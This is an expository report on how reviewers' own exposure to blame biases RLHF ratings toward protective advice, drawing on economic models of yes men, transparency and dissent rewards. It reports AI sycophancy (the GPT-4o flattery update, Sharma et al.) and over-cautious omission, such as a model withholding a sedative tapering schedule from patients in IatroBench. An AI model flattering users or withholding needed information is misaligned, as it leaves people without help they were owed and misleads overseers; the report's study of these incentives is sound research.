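# How to hold the human reviewers of AI accountable without rewarding advice that protects them

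## How a reviewer's own risk enters an AI system's reward

Before a company releases a chatbot or an advice tool, paid raters compare its answers and mark the better one. After release, professionals such as accountants and nurses use it at work and approve or reject what it recommends. In this report, *reviewer* means anyone whose rating or approval of an AI system's output affects its training or use.

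A client may sue over advice that a reviewer approved, or a manager may hold it against the reviewer when deciding on a promotion. *Exposure* is the blame, career damage or legal liability that a reviewer expects if the advice turns out badly. An exposed reviewer has a reason to favour *protective advice*, which lowers the reviewer's exposure but serves its purpose less well than other advice would. *Candid advice* states the system's best assessment regardless of the consequences for the reviewer. If reviewers' ratings reflect a preference for protective advice, a system trained on those ratings learns to produce it.

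### From ratings to reward

Reviewers' judgments usually enter an AI system's reward through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the process into three steps. First, developers train a language model to answer questions. Second, they collect human judgments, typically of the form "answer A is better than answer B", and train another model, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number. Third, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

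The standard reward model turns the gap between two answers' scores into a probability. If answer A scores *d* points more than answer B, the predicted probability that a person will prefer A is 1/(1 + e^−d). A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. It doesn't use the reasons for those choices, so a rater who preferred an answer because it was correct leaves the same record as one who preferred it because it was safe to sign.

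People's preferences do affect an AI system's behaviour through its reward. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour. This is the company's early assessment, and the update included several changes, so it cannot show that the clicks were the cause. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most evidence of this kind is observational.

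For mathematics and code, developers can often train an AI system without human opinion by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. Advice on a tax return or a course of treatment can rarely be checked when a reviewer has to rate it, so developers use the reviewer's judgment in place of the result.

### Who answers to whom

A reviewer holds an AI system accountable through ratings, which determine what habits it keeps after training. The reviewer is in turn accountable to an employer, a court or the public.

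In *Strategic Evaluation*, Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023) model this structure, although they had hiring, university grades and sport in mind. Earlier work on people gaming tests mostly used two players, the person tested and the evaluator. Laufer and colleagues add society, which delegates the testing to the evaluator and holds the evaluator accountable for it. For each candidate, they ask whether a pass would serve society, whether it would serve the evaluator, and whether the candidate actually passes.

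Their account of grade inflation is the closest parallel to protective advice. Students want high grades, and the university wants successful graduates and generous alumni, so both gain from lenient marking. Everyone who relies on grades for information loses. In this analogy, the AI system is the student and the reviewer is the university. Protective advice passes review and suits the reviewer but serves the public worse. The analogy is loose in one respect, because students want high grades, whereas training can make high-scoring answers more frequent without the AI system wanting anything.

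The law does not settle how much the second relation affects a reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an AI agent that froze borrowers' accounts with the approval of a human who reviewed three hundred proposals a day. Under European and Indian data protection law, the organisation stays accountable whatever its reviewer approved. The reviewer may still be blamed, becoming what the scholar Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person positioned to absorb responsibility for a failure who lacked the authority or information to prevent it. According to *Don't blame me* (2026), people are morally responsible for an outcome only if their actions caused it and they understood the situation well enough. Organisations therefore need to tell overseers where their responsibility ends, or overseers may become scapegoats. Because exposure depends on what a reviewer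 expects, one who expects unfair blame has as much reason to prefer protective advice as one who expects to be blamed fairly.

### An invented example

In this invented case, an accounting firm uses an AI system to draft tax advice. Its accountants rate each draft by how willing they would be to approve it, and their ratings help train the system. One client has an expense that is probably deductible. A candid draft recommends claiming it and warns that the tax office may object, while a protective draft recommends leaving it off the return.

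Usefulness measures what the advice is worth to the client, averaged over good and bad outcomes. The candid draft has usefulness 8, which already allows for the claims that fail, and the protective draft has 5. The candid draft also carries a 20% chance that the accountant takes the blame, and blame costs the accountant 20 on the same scale. The protective draft carries a 2% chance of the same blame, since few clients ever find out about a deduction they did not claim. The accountant's rating is

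rating = usefulness − *w* × (chance of blame × cost of blame)

where *w* is the weight the accountant gives to personal exposure. The candid draft therefore scores 8 − 4*w* and the protective draft 5 − 0.4*w*. The last column below treats these ratings as rewards and puts the gap through the reward model's formula.

| *w* | Candid draft | Protective draft | Predicted share preferring the candid draft |
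|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.8 | 77% |
| 0.83 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 4.6 | 35% |

The ranking reverses when *w* exceeds about 0.83, the point where 8 − 4*w* equals 5 − 0.4*w*. An accountant with *w* = 1 gives a point of personal loss the same weight as a point of benefit to the client. That is not extremely selfish, but it is enough to make the accountant prefer the worse advice.

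Training can turn a 65% preference for the protective draft into a much stronger one. At the optimum Lambert derives, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β), where β sets how firmly training holds the system to its earlier behaviour. With only two possible answers, the 0.6-point reward gap multiplies the odds of the protective one by e^(0.6/β). That factor is 1.8 at β = 1 and about 400 at β = 0.1. In the second case, a system that used to give the candid answer nine times in ten would end up giving the protective one about 98% of the time. Real training runs move towards this optimum but stop short of it.

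The accountants were asked which draft they would rather approve, and they answered truthfully. (If they had been asked which draft was more useful to the client, the same ratings would have been misreports.) The reward model did not malfunction. Lambert discusses a common failure in which a system exploits errors in its reward model, so its answers get worse while its score rises. Here, the harm would remain even if the reward model predicted the accountants' ratings perfectly, because the ratings themselves contain the exposure term. More ratings from the same accountants would contain it too.

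### Flattery and justified caution

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to say what its audience wants to hear. Its more familiar form is flattery, which serves the audience's opinions. Protective advice is another form, which serves the audience's safety. The two can lead to opposite advice. If an accountant has just said that a deduction looks fine, the flattering answer is to claim it and the protective answer is to leave it off.

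Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested AI assistants for flattery in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked the assistants to comment on a piece of text, then asked again with a line added in which the user claimed to like or dislike it. The comments changed to reflect the user's stated taste, even though the text stayed the same. One possible remedy is to have someone other than the question's writer rate the answers, an idea Lambert credits to the researcher John Schulman. This would do little about protective advice, because the second rater also answers to an employer.

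Justified caution differs from protective advice because the careful answer is more useful. Suppose the penalty for a failed claim were heavy enough to lower the candid draft's average usefulness from 8 to 4. Leaving the expense off would then be the better advice at *w* = 0, and an accountant could favour it without a selfish motive. To distinguish flattery, justified caution and protective advice, one would hold the tax question fixed and change one factor at a time. Flattery changes with the accountant's stated opinion, justified caution with the client's penalty, and protective advice with the accountant's exposure, for instance when the firm promises to cover any claim against its staff.

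The nearest existing design comes from medicine. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 60 clinical scenarios, 44 of which form pairs that present the same case once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. In one pair, the patient has ten days left of a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. Claude Opus gave a tapering schedule in all five answers to the doctor and in none of the five to the patient. Six further scenarios served as controls in which caution was the right answer. Across five models, answers to patients left out more of what mattered than answers to doctors, by 0.38 points on a scale from 0 to 4 under one AI grader and 0.22 under another.

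For actions that conflicted with the models' safety training, answers to patients included the needed step about 13 percentage points less often. For other actions there was no significant difference. A general lack of knowledge or tendency toward short answers would not produce that pattern. Gringras compares it with defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests to guard against lawsuits. But the two versions of each case also differed in wording and in at least one clinical detail, so the gap does not isolate the effect of who was asking. The comparison also did not vary a reviewer's exposure to risk.

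Varying the question may also fail to detect the problem, because training on the accountants' ratings might have made protective advice the system's default. It would then recommend leaving the expense off whether or not anybody mentions liability. A more reliable test is to vary the raters' exposure by randomly assigning accountants to rate with or without their names attached, and to check whether the anonymous group rates the candid draft higher. Developers could also train one system on each set of ratings and compare the advice.

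### Four proposals

In *blind outcome scoring*, an assessor scores the advice knowing what later happened but not who gave the advice, who approved it or who agreed with whom. In the example, this score replaces the rating. The assessor has no exposure, so *w* is 0 and the drafts score 8 and 5 on average over many cases. A single return shows only one outcome, and when the client leaves the expense off, nobody learns what a claim would have brought. The scoring form also matters, because even a blinded assessor will approve of protective advice if the form has no adequate place to record what the client lost. Gringras had a second AI grader score the same answers on a simpler rubric, and it found no harm from omission in 87% of the answers that the first grader had marked down for it. Two physicians who used the simpler rubric agreed with the second grader about as well as with each other,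 or better.

*Rewarding vindicated dissent* pays a reviewer for a minority judgment that later evidence shows to have been right. In the accountant's sum, the candid draft trails by 0.6 at *w* = 1. If the accountant backs it against colleagues and the claim succeeds 80% of the time, adding a bonus worth more than 0.75 puts the candid draft ahead. There was dissent of this sort before OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because user data were favourable. It became clear within days that those testers were right, whereas a tax dispute can take years. The bonus also shrinks as it succeeds, since a reviewer whom everyone agrees with is no longer dissenting.

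*Separating standing from agreement* means that pay and promotion no longer depend on how often a reviewer's ratings match those of colleagues or superiors. It targets *career concerns*, the incentive to act in ways that make others think one is capable. In the example, it reduces the 20-point penalty for blame. Part of that penalty may come from the failed claim itself and part from having approved what nobody else would have. If the second part is more than a sixth of the total, removing it makes the candid draft rank first again. The change doesn't affect how much a client's lawsuit would cost the accountant.

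*Rotating reviewers* moves people between systems, clients or teams on a schedule, which changes whose exposure enters the ratings and for how long. This achieves little on its own, because if every accountant in the firm has a *w* of 1, the average is 1 however often they change places. Rotation has to lower the chance of blame. If half of all complaints arrived after the accountant had moved on and were never traced to them, the chances would fall to 10% and 1%, and the candid draft would win by 6 to 4.8. That accountant would also have less reason to read the draft carefully, but a newcomer has no earlier approvals to defend.

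### Two meanings of "blind"

The term "blinding" covers two different arrangements. Blind outcome scoring hides identities and agreement from the person scoring the outcomes. The other arrangement hides the outcome from the person judging the decision, who receives the file as it stood on the day of approval and assesses whether approving was reasonable given what the accountant knew.

Suppose the tax office rejects a deduction. The identity-blind assessor knows that the claim failed and records a bad result. This is *outcome accountability*, judging by how things turned out, and it is fair to the advice only when the assessor averages over many returns. The outcome-blind judge sees a claim with good prospects and a proper warning to the client, and may well find nothing wrong. Judging how the reviewer reached the decision, known as *process accountability*, directly affects the accountant's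 20% chance of blame. If such a judge cleared three out of four accountants whose approved claims had failed, the chance would drop to 5% and the candid draft would score 7 at *w* = 1.

A firm can use both arrangements, but one person cannot be both assessor and judge on the same case, because the assessor needs a fact that the judge must not have. Identity-blind scoring can increase reviewers' exposure if the firm later matches the scores to names and punishes individual failures.

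## Formal models of advice when the judge's reputation is at stake

The tax example assumed fixed numbers for the accountant's chance of being blamed and the harm that blame would do. Economists have built models in which the pressure to avoid blame arises from what a judge can see and what the judge has to guess. They call the person who needs the advice or work the *principal*, and the person who supplies it the *agent* or *expert*.

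These models could apply both to a reviewer judging an AI system and to an employer judging the reviewer. The reviewer has a career, like the experts in the models, but some of the assumptions fail for the AI system because it has only a training reward. The models also show only what follows from their assumptions. Experiments and field studies are needed to find out how often real reviewers and employers meet those assumptions.

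### Paying a worker to agree

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, asks why workers conform to a supervisor's opinion. In the model, a boss needs to estimate some quantity, and a worker can learn more about it by working harder. Nobody will ever learn the true value, so the boss cannot pay for accuracy. Instead, she pays the worker more the closer his report comes to her own rough estimate. Harder work brings his report closer to the truth and so, on average, closer to her estimate. But if he gets a hint of what she thinks, he can also earn more by shifting his report toward her opinion.

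Suppose nobody knew anything about the quantity beforehand (a flat prior) and all errors are independent. The worker's own signal is 10, with an error variance of 1. The boss's estimate has an error variance of 4. The worker hasn't seen that estimate, but he has a hint that it is 20, with a further error variance of 5.

An honest worker would make some use of the hint, because the boss's estimate contains information about the quantity. As evidence about the quantity, the hint has an error variance of 4 + 5 = 9. Weighting each number by one over its error variance gives the honest report:

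(10 × 1 + 20 × 1/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 11

If pay falls with the squared gap between the worker's report and the boss's estimate, the worker earns the most by reporting his best guess of that estimate. His own signal suggests 10, with an error variance of 1 + 4 = 5, and the hint suggests 20, also with an error variance of 5. He therefore weights them equally and reports 15. One point of the shift from 10 to 15 is legitimate learning from the hint, and the other four come from the pay rule. Without the hint, his honest report and his best-paid report would both have been 10.

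Someone who reads only the report gets an error variance of 2.5, instead of the 0.9 an honest report would give. The boss can do a little better if she knows all the variances. She can double the report and subtract her own estimate, which leaves the worker's signal plus the error in the hint. Combining that with her own estimate gives her an error variance of 2.4, compared with 0.84 if the report were honest and 4 if she had no worker.

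Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a blog post that explains the model, advises the boss to hide her opinion until the last possible moment. If she pays workers for agreeing with each other, it says she should try to stop them from comparing notes. Psychologists have tested the first idea by telling only some people their audience's views. Prendergast makes a more drastic suggestion, that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay. Doing so keeps the worker honest but leaves him no financial reason to try hard.

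Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that trade-off. They show that with optimally designed contracts the worker will both make the effort and tell the truth. The example suggests one way to get close to this. The boss could ask the worker for two numbers, his guess at her estimate and his own view of the quantity, and pay only for the guess. He would still have a reason to make the effort, since a better signal improves the guess, and reporting 11 as his own view would not reduce his pay. But it would not increase his pay either, so even a small reason to distort that number, such as a reviewer's fear of a lawsuit, would be enough to make it unreliable.

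Training on ratings shares this model's central feature, which is that the reward comes from matching someone's judgment in cases where nobody can check the truth. Training therefore favours the equivalent of 15 over the equivalent of 11. The stated likes and dislikes in Sharma and colleagues' prompts were hints in this sense. Hiding the reviewer's opinion in a given case helps less than it would with a worker, because the reward model has already learned from thousands of ratings what reviewers tend to prefer. Averaging over many bosses would remove most of their errors, which scatter around the truth, but averaging ratings does not remove the effect of exposure, which pushes them all in the same direction.

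The part of Prendergast's model about effort does not carry over to AI training. A firm pays for agreement to make a worker try harder, and it can stop if it accepts less effort. Developers who stopped using ratings would have little left to train on for subjects like tax. The whole model does apply to the human reviewer. If an employer has been promoting reviewers who agree with a senior colleague, no longer basing their standing on agreement amounts to Prendergast's flat pay. Reviewers are then free to say what they think, but they have one less reason to read the draft carefully.

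Competition between reviewers may not solve the problem. In *Yes Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins study employees who compete on rank and use private information to make an investment decision. The competition can make their decisions agree too much with preconceived notions. Reviewers who compare two AI answers are also running a contest, though the answers, unlike the employees, do not gather information.

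### Seeing the action or seeing its consequence

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2004) models an expert who wants the principal to think he is able, because she will decide whether to keep him. She cannot tie his pay to his performance. Prat distinguishes between her seeing the expert's action and seeing its consequence. An investor, for instance, might see which shares a fund manager bought, or only the fund's return.

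In Prat's example, the manager chooses between established companies ("blue chips") and small technology firms. Each does better half the time, and half of all managers are able. An able manager always recognises a good year for technology but can only guess in a good year for blue chips. Other managers always guess. A signal in favour of technology is therefore evidence that the manager is able. If the investor could see the signals themselves, she would think a manager with a technology signal 60% likely to be able, and one with a blue-chip signal 33% likely.

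Suppose a manager's signal favours blue chips and is right with probability 2/3. We can use Prat's figures to calculate the average probability the investor will assign to his being able if she expects managers to follow their signals.

| What the investor sees | He buys blue chips, as his signal suggests | He buys technology shares |
|---|---|---|
| Return only | 51% | 42% |
| Shares and return | 33% | 56% |
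| Shares only | 33% | 60% |

(The first row uses a belief of 1/3 after a bad return. Prat's draft prints 2/5, apparently a slip, since the investor's beliefs would then fail to average back to one half.)

When the investor sees only the return, the manager does best by following his signal, and the fund makes the right choice five times in eight. If she can also see which shares he buys, he does better by buying technology whatever his signal. Every manager then makes the same choice, so the fund is right only half the time and the investor learns nothing about which managers are able.

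Prat's mechanism produces protective advice only where people see caution as a sign of ability, because experts move towards whatever people expect of an able colleague. It would favour the protective draft in an accounting firm that admires people who spot hidden risks, but it would favour claiming in a firm that admires bold claims.

Prat also works out exactly when seeing the action does harm. Call the state that the more flattering signal points to the "smart" state, here a good year for technology. Seeing the action is harmless if

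D₀ / D₁ ≥ (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (*f* / *h*)

D₁ is the able expert's advantage over a less able one in recognising the smart state, and D₀ is the able expert's advantage in recognising the other state. The prior probability of the smart state is *p*. Averaged over experts, the smart signal appears with probability *h* in the smart state and *f* in the other. In the example, D₀ is 0 and D₁ is 1/2, so the left side is 0. The right side is 1 × (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, and the condition fails. It would hold if able managers also recognised blue-chip years at least 75% of the time. The harm therefore arises when able experts have a much larger advantage in one state than in the other. If the condition holds, experts follow their signals even when observed, and the principal gains from observing because she learns more about them.

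A principal will find it hard to keep a promise not to check what an expert did, because once he has acted, she always gains by checking. She gains most when ability shows mainly in one kind of case, which is also when the promise is most valuable before he acts. An employer who wants the benefit of such a promise would need a barrier to checking that managers cannot remove later.

Occasional checks on an expert's actions need not make the expert conform. Prat proves that the more often the principal sees consequences, the more often she can see actions without causing conformity, because an expert who fakes the smart signal risks a visible failure. In the example, an investor who sees every return can inspect up to two in seven portfolios, chosen at random, before managers start to conform. If she sees only half of the returns, the limit falls to about 15%. Prat finds a similar order of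 events in Sweden's freedom of information law, which lets citizens get the papers behind a decision only after the government has implemented it. An employer who inspects a reviewer's approvals years before the tax office rules on them matches the table's bottom row, where the incentive to conform is strongest.

Blind outcome scoring can follow Prat's advice if the assessor sees both the advice and the result but gives the manager only a total score for each reviewer. Judging a decision without knowing its outcome looks riskier, because the judge sees the action but not its consequence. But this judge also sees the file, whereas Prat's principal never sees the expert's private signal. If the file contains the evidence the accountant had, the judge can check whether the decision followed from it. The accountant is then under pressure to conform when relying on something the file leaves out,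 such as a hunch based on experience.

Someone who rates an AI system's fresh answer is also judging an action before seeing its consequences, and may rate the answer highly because it resembles an able adviser's. The AI case differs in that the investor can form any opinion she likes once she has the evidence, while a developer who has outcome data can fix the reward in advance. The developer can give every correct recommendation the same reward, however clever it looks, but nobody can fix an employer's opinion of a reviewer in that way.

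Prat holds that information about consequences always helps the principal. Fox and Van Weelden (2012), in *Costly transparency*, reply that this depends on how much harm each kind of error does. When the principal can see consequences, the expert is more likely to choose the action most likely to match the facts. That can be the wrong choice if one kind of error does far more harm than the other. Suppose an accountant thinks a claim has a 70% chance of success. Success is worth 1 to the client, and failure brings a penalty of 10. The claim is worth 0.7 − 3 = −2.3 on average, so the client should not make it. An accountant whose reputation depends on being right will recommend it anyway, because it will probably succeed.

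Fox and Van Weelden also find that when the facts strongly favour one state from the start, the principal does best if she sees either the action or its consequence, but not both. Their objection about the harm from errors is easier to meet in training than in a career. A developer can weight each error in the reward by the harm it does, provided someone has measured that harm. An employer who remembers only how often a reviewer was wrong does not weight the errors this way.

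### Judging results without watching the work

Prat's expert makes a single choice, whereas the official in Liu's *Motivating Careerists* (2026) decides whether to launch a reform and then how hard to work on it. The official knows whether the reform is sound, but his superior does not. An unsound reform always fails, while a sound one succeeds with a probability equal to his effort. Some officials share the superior's wish for successful reform, and others prefer the status quo. The superior always sees whether a reform took place, and she decides at the end whether to keep the official.

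Liu examines how the outcome changes as she sees more. The figures here come from putting numbers into his formulas, with a successful reform worth 1, a failed one worth −1, keeping the post worth 6, and his parameter for how easy effort is set at 0.2.

If the superior sees only that a reform took place, every official launches one, sound or not. An official who shares her aims works hard enough for a sound reform to succeed 20% of the time, and the others do no work. If she also sees the results, officials launch only sound reforms, which succeed 80% of the time under officials who share her aims and 60% under the rest. Success is now evidence of shared aims, so officials know she has good reason to keep only those who succeed.

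Letting the principal see the effort as well can undo this. An official may work so hard that she becomes almost sure of his loyalty, and the reform may still fail through bad luck. She would want to keep him, so her threat to dismiss anyone who fails is no longer credible. Officials then focus on working hard where she can see it. Liu concludes that a principal can credibly reward good results only if she sees the consequences but not the details of implementation.

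Letting the superior see only the official's choice is always worst, but full visibility can beat the middle arrangement, in which the superior sees only results. With the same numbers, full visibility has more than one possible outcome. In the better one, officials who share the superior's aims work hard enough for every sound reform to succeed, and the rest keep the status quo. In the others, all officials launch reforms, including unsound ones. Full visibility can come out ahead, for example, when the better outcome occurs and the superior cares a great deal about identifying like-minded officials.

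Rewarding results also removes officials who were right to keep the status quo. Liu accepts this because excusing inaction would let reluctant officials avoid reform. The scheme would do more harm in an accounting firm. Liu's official knows for certain when a reform will fail, so he gains nothing by trying it, but an accountant can only estimate a claim's chance of success. If the firm kept only accountants whose approved claims succeeded, those who wanted to keep their jobs would gamble with the client's money instead of giving protective advice. They would approve a claim with a 10% chance of success rather than leave it off.

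Some AI systems both choose a course and carry it out. One might, for example, pick a tax position and then prepare the return. Liu's model, which combines choice and effort, fits such systems reasonably well. Its credibility problem does not, because that problem comes from a superior who reconsiders after seeing how hard the official worked. A developer can read a complete log of what the system did and still reward only the result. But if human reviewers rate the log, their opinion of the work affects the reward again, and the system begins to benefit from visible diligence.

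### How a good reputation can make advice cautious

Senior experts often seem to recommend risky options less than juniors do. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, offer a model to explain this. An expert recommends either a safe or a risky option to a principal, who always follows safe advice and is more likely to follow risky advice if the expert has a high reputation. If the risky option goes ahead, it succeeds or fails publicly, whereas the safe option reveals nothing about the expert and leaves his reputation unchanged.

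Let *G* be what the expert gains from a visible success, *L* what he loses from a visible failure, and *b* any bonus for success. He recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is at least

*L* / (*G* + *b* + *L*)

With *G* = 1, *L* = 1 and no bonus, the threshold is 50%. If an established expert loses 5 from a failure but still gains only 1 from a success, his threshold is 83%. The deduction in the tax example succeeds 80% of the time, so on the same evidence the junior would recommend claiming it and the senior would recommend leaving it off.

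This pattern depends on the assumption that a failure harms experts more as their reputation rises, and that the gain from success does not grow enough to make up for it. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that the pattern can reverse, with senior experts taking more risks, if successes become more informative at high reputation. They propose ways to test the model but do not test it. The assumption that safe advice leaves a reputation unchanged also understates the risk of caution, since colleagues may well draw conclusions about someone who never recommends anything risky.

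Lowering the career stakes would not change the advice of an expert who cares only about reputation, because the threshold depends on the ratio of *L* to *G*. Doubling or halving both leaves it at 83%. Lower stakes do help when the expert also cares about the client, as the accountant in the tax example does. A bonus of 4 for success would lower the senior's threshold to 50%, and protection after an honest failure would also lower it by reducing *L*. Extra layers of approval don't make advice more candid in this model. A committee that blocks half of all risky recommendations would halve the risks that the organisation takes, but experts would still recommend the same things because a blocked recommendation doesn't affect their reputation.

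Rotating reviewers between teams could help if they arrived with little reputation to lose, but people who move within one firm usually keep the reputation they had.

The threshold formula holds for any reward of this shape. If training gave an AI system 1 for a success, −5 for a failure and 0 for safe advice, its highest-scoring policy would be to recommend the risky option only when the chance of success was above 83%. The link with reputation has no counterpart in training, because a training rule doesn't become harsher as the system's record improves. Reputation could still affect training through the raters. Developers may prefer distinguished experts for this role, and if Lukyanov and Vlasova are right about senior experts, these experts' ratings would favour more protective advice than those of juniors with less to lose.

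### When someone also judges the judge

The principals in these models want good decisions, but a reviewer may have other aims. The three-player model of Laufer and colleagues is more useful when that happens. They consider an evaluation good if it passes a case exactly when the case serves society.

The accountant's review falls short of that standard at *w* = 1, but at *w* = 0 the candid draft would suit both the client and the accountant. The conflict arises because the people who judge the accountant count claims that failed and overlook deductions that nobody claimed. Prat's question of what the judge sees therefore also applies to the people who judge the reviewer.

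In Prendergast's model, a boss should conceal her opinion. But bosses surrounded by yes men usually make their views plain, according to a post on Overcoming Bias. One explanation in the post is that a boss's own bosses judge her the way she judges her subordinates, by comparing their opinions with hers. If her whole team disagrees with her, she looks incompetent, so she makes sure the team knows what she thinks. The argument is informal, and the post also suggests that bosses may simply be displaying dominance.

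The same reasoning suggests a danger for AI review if a firm trains a system on its reviewers' ratings and then judges the reviewers by how often they agree with the system. The system would learn to match the reviewers' ratings, while reviewers concerned about their careers would adjust those ratings to agree with the system. Agreement would rise, and the firm might mistake that for quality, even though neither the training nor the evaluation takes account of what happens to clients.

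Such an arrangement can be hard to leave. Laufer and colleagues cite research on grade inflation showing that the share of A grades at 200 American colleges and universities rose from 15% in 1960 to 43% in 2009. A university that returned to strict marking on its own would put its graduates at a disadvantage. A reviewer who alone approved candid drafts would likewise be the only one blamed for the failures.

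The three-player model's treatment of the evaluator applies to AI with little change, because reviewers and their employers are people and organisations with interests, but its treatment of the subject applies less well. Laufer and colleagues ask whether a candidate who games a test is acting unethically or resisting an unfair test. When the subject is an AI system shaped by training, that question should be put to the developer who chose the ratings.

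Adding another judge may not help, because the new judge may share the interests of those it oversees. Laufer and colleagues describe how the organisers of the 2021 Tokyo Olympics spent heavily on a springy running track that would help athletes break records. The sport's governing body limits how springy a track may be, but it also gains publicity from dramatic events. Overcoming Bias makes a similar point about firms, where a senior manager may avoid exposing a bad subordinate he hired or promoted. An AI company's audit team would have the same conflict of interest if its own standing depended on the reviewers looking reliable.

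## Payment rules that reward dissent or protect honest failure

Most of the remedies so far change what a judge sees, but an employer can also change what it pays reviewers for. It might pay reviewers who were right when their colleagues were wrong, or compensate those whose sound advice failed anyway. Researchers have worked out both ideas mathematically, and both depend on somebody eventually learning what happened.

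### Paying people who are right when others are wrong

*Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Mann and Helbing, 2017) models a large group predicting a yes-or-no event, such as whether an economy will grow faster than its trend. Many independent factors decide the event, and some matter more than others. Each person can watch only one factor and votes for the outcome it favors. The majority vote is the group's prediction. After the event, people who earned less switch to the factors that higher earners watched.

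In an accounting firm, one reviewer might read the case law while another goes through the client's receipts. If all ten reviewers read the case law, their ten votes hold little more information than one. The pay rule matters in this model because it determines what reviewers look at.

Suppose ten reviewers vote 8 to 2 on whether a tax claim will succeed, and such a majority is right 70% of the time. Paying for accuracy alone gives 1 to each reviewer who is right, so a dissenter can expect 0.3 and a majority member 0.7. Prediction markets work more like a fixed fund that the winners share. With a fund of 10, two dissenters who prove right get 5 each, so a dissenter expects 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and a majority member expects 0.7 × 10/8 = 0.875. If there were three dissenters and the majority were still right 70% of the time, everyone would expect 1. Mann and Helbing's proposal, *minority rewards*,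 gives 1 to a person who is right when fewer than half of the others are right. With two dissenters, each dissenter then expects 0.3 and a majority member expects nothing.

These sums use the paper's definitions. A correct vote earns *f*(*z*), where *z* is the share of the group that voted the same way. *f*(*z*) is 1 under pay for accuracy and 1/*z* under the shared fund. Under minority rewards, it is 1 when *z* is below one half and 0 when *z* is above.

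| Rule | Dissenter expects | Majority member expects | Accuracy of a large group with 10,000 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for accuracy | 0.3 | 0.7 | about 51% |
| Shared fund | 1.5 | 0.875 | about 65% |
| Minority rewards | 0.3 | 0 | close to 100% |

With fewer than ten factors, every rule gives over 90% accuracy. The rules differ when many small factors matter. Pay for accuracy draws nearly everyone to the most important factor, which alone gives 51% accuracy (calculated from Mann and Helbing's formula). The shared fund spreads people over only the top tenth of the factors. Both rules do worse than assigning people evenly to all the factors, which gives about 80%.

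Minority rewards do better because they pay out only when the majority was wrong, so people move only towards information the group lacked. Mann and Helbing also tried paying people whose side had less than 40% of the vote, or less than 60%, and both cutoffs lowered accuracy.

Mann (2022), in *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition*, found that people who decide in turn and earn only from their own accuracy tend to follow earlier choices. Penalizing popular choices makes their decisions less alike. Experiments on groups in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* suggest a similar pattern.

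### Paying people who move the group towards the truth

Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026), in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, describe a related rule from a paper they wrote with Long Wang, *Individual incentives that promote collective intelligence* (2025). Write *Y* for the right answer and *Ŷ* for the group's answer, each +1 for yes or −1 for no. A person's own opinion *y* is positive for yes and negative for no, and larger when the person feels more strongly. The person earns

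*y* × (*Y* − *Ŷ*)

When the group is right, the bracket is 0 and nobody gains or loses. When the group wrongly says no, the bracket is 2, so people who leaned towards yes gain and people who leaned towards no lose. In the 8-to-2 vote, with every opinion at strength 1, a dissenter expects 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and a majority member expects −0.6. The same people win as under minority rewards, but the majority now also pays a fine when it is wrong. Groups that learn by copying their higher earners become almost perfectly accurate under this rule, as long as the factors simply add up.

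Suppose a couple can claim a tax relief only if exactly one of them earns more than a certain limit, and half of all people earn more than that. A reviewer who sees one spouse's income learns nothing about whether the couple qualifies, and adding up the opinions of such reviewers does not help. Wang and colleagues prove that no pay rule can make a single vote of this kind work.

A group can solve such problems by voting in layers, where teams vote first and the majority of their verdicts decides. The pay rule then needs one change so that people earn or lose only when their own opinion could have tipped their team's verdict. In simulations with about 10,000 people, layered voting with this change reached 92% to 97% accuracy on four problems with two factors each. On problems where the factors don't simply add up, layered voting without the change did no better than chance.

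An AI company with raters, team leads and a release committee also decides in layers. Under the layered rule, nobody in an 8-to-2 team would earn anything, even if the two dissenters were right, because no single vote could have changed the result. So Mann and Helbing's advice to reward people who were right when most of their peers were wrong may not suit every organisation. The layered rule is also harder to run. Wang and colleagues concede that institutions may misjudge whose opinion was decisive, and each extra layer makes rewards rarer, which slows learning.

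### Dissent for show

People in these models vote mechanically based on what they observe. They can change what they observe, but unlike real reviewers, they cannot look at the evidence, guess how their colleagues will vote and then choose the vote that pays best.

Suppose all ten reviewers have the same evidence, and it makes one answer 70% likely. Under pay for accuracy, they all vote for that answer. Under the shared fund, some of them expect to earn more by dissenting. At 8 to 2, a majority member expects a payment of 0.875 for staying and 1 for becoming the third dissenter, so one of them switches. The vote settles at 7 to 3, with three people backing an answer they think is probably wrong. This does little harm, because the majority is still right 70% of the time and the split reflects the true odds.

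Minority rewards do worse here. Majority members earn nothing, so each gains by switching to the minority until the vote is 5 to 5. Anyone who switches after that joins a majority of six and earns nothing. The group ties on a question where every member knew the likelier answer. The rule Wang and colleagues describe has a similar weakness, because anyone who expects the group to be wrong some of the time gains by opposing it, and gains twice as much by opposing it twice as strongly.

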